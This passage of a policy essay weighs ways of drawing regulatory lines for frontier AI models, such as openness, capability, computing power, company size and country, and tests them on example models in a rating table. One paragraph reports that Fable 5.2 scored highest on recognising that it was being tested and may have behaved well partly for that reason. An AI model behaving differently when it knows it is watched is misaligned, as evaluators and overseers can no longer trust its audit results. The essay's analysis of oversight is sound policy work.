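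K3 is much closer to the frontier. When it was released, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, noted that one independent index ranked it third and another ranked it second. It is harder to judge how well Moonshot documented K3, but the argument over distillation, in which Lambert had to reason from release dates, suggests that outsiders lack good records of its training. Here the openness and capability laws can both stop the release if the model fails, which disclosure alone cannot do. But Moonshot is in Beijing, so unless China cooperated, American and European governments could enforce any of the three laws only by limiting the company's access to their markets.

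In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Fable 5.2 scored 2.67 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19. Fable also scored highest on a measure of whether a model recognises that it is being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because of the test. Readers can take this into account only because Anthropic disclosed both results. An outside reviewer could go further and look at how the model behaves in ordinary work. The openness law would require nothing of Fable, though Fable is stronger than K3 and is used worldwide.

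Anthropic's November model has the same owner, but the capability law treats it differently. The law requires testing before release, so a company can use the model internally for months without having to test it. Kaplan's December proposal would close much of this gap by having independent evaluators work inside the company and test unreleased models. Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period, in which a company would wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research. Both proposals regulate conduct inside the company, so a capability law that included them would cover part of what the conduct law covers.

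The conduct law formally covers the November model, but outsiders may still learn little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Because much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, the public has to rely on METR's judgment, whereas a regulator with access to all of it could form its own view.

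The stolen model is hypothetical. The nearest case is the leak of Stable Diffusion, whose developer planned to publish the weights anyway. A thief who keeps the weights secret has the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, while defenders and researchers get no copy. Under the openness law the model is still closed, because the public can't download it. Only the security part of the conduct law could prevent the theft. After a theft, test results would help the authorities work out what the thief can do and whom to warn. Developers don't seem to think their security is finished. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on weight security and alignment.

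Sorting the same systems by company size would group Fable 5.2 with the November model and leave out Olmo, which is sensible. It would also cover the stolen model if a large company had trained it. If Washington drew the line by country, it would single out K3, along with the stolen model if that had been taken from a Chinese developer.

### How the lines score

The table applies the five tests for a good dividing line. The ratings are judgements and assume duties like those in the comparison above. For computing power and company size, these are the duties in the conduct law. For country, the duty is to keep the model out of the market.

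| Line | Tracks the danger | Observable before harm | Hard to evade | Developer can fulfil the duty | Covers time before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Transparency, review and security | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Good |
| Capability | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Computing power | Fair, getting worse | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Company size | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Good |
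| Country | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Openness gets a "poor" for observability because a regulator can be certain of it only after the weights are public. The openness and capability laws get only a "fair" for their duties because, although anyone can run the tests, nobody yet knows how to make a tampering test rigorous or measure the risk of losing control.

Transparency, review and security are only moderately related to how dangerous a model is. They show how carefully a developer works, which matters a great deal for a frontier model and hardly at all for one that recognises leaf diseases. A test based on them would fail a secretive company with a harmless product and might pass an open company with a dangerous one. Capability is a better guide to which models deserve attention, but a regulator often learns what a model can do only from the disclosures and reviews required by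 a law on developers' conduct.

The table overstates the merits of company size, which has the best row. Size is easy to observe and hard to fake, but it determines only who has duties. Its good ratings for covering the time before release come from the conduct duties attached to it. Without them, a large company would only have to register. The ratings for computing power also benefit from attached conduct duties. Computing power has the further weakness that outsiders have tended to overestimate how much of it Anthropic's models used, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

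The developer's country rates worst as a dividing line because Chinese developers can't meet the duty by building a safer model. Its rating for tracking the danger would rise to at least "fair" for purchases by the army or a power company, where the worry is a hidden flaw or pressure from a foreign government. Its other ratings would improve too, because a buyer can refuse a supplier who won't prove where a model came from.
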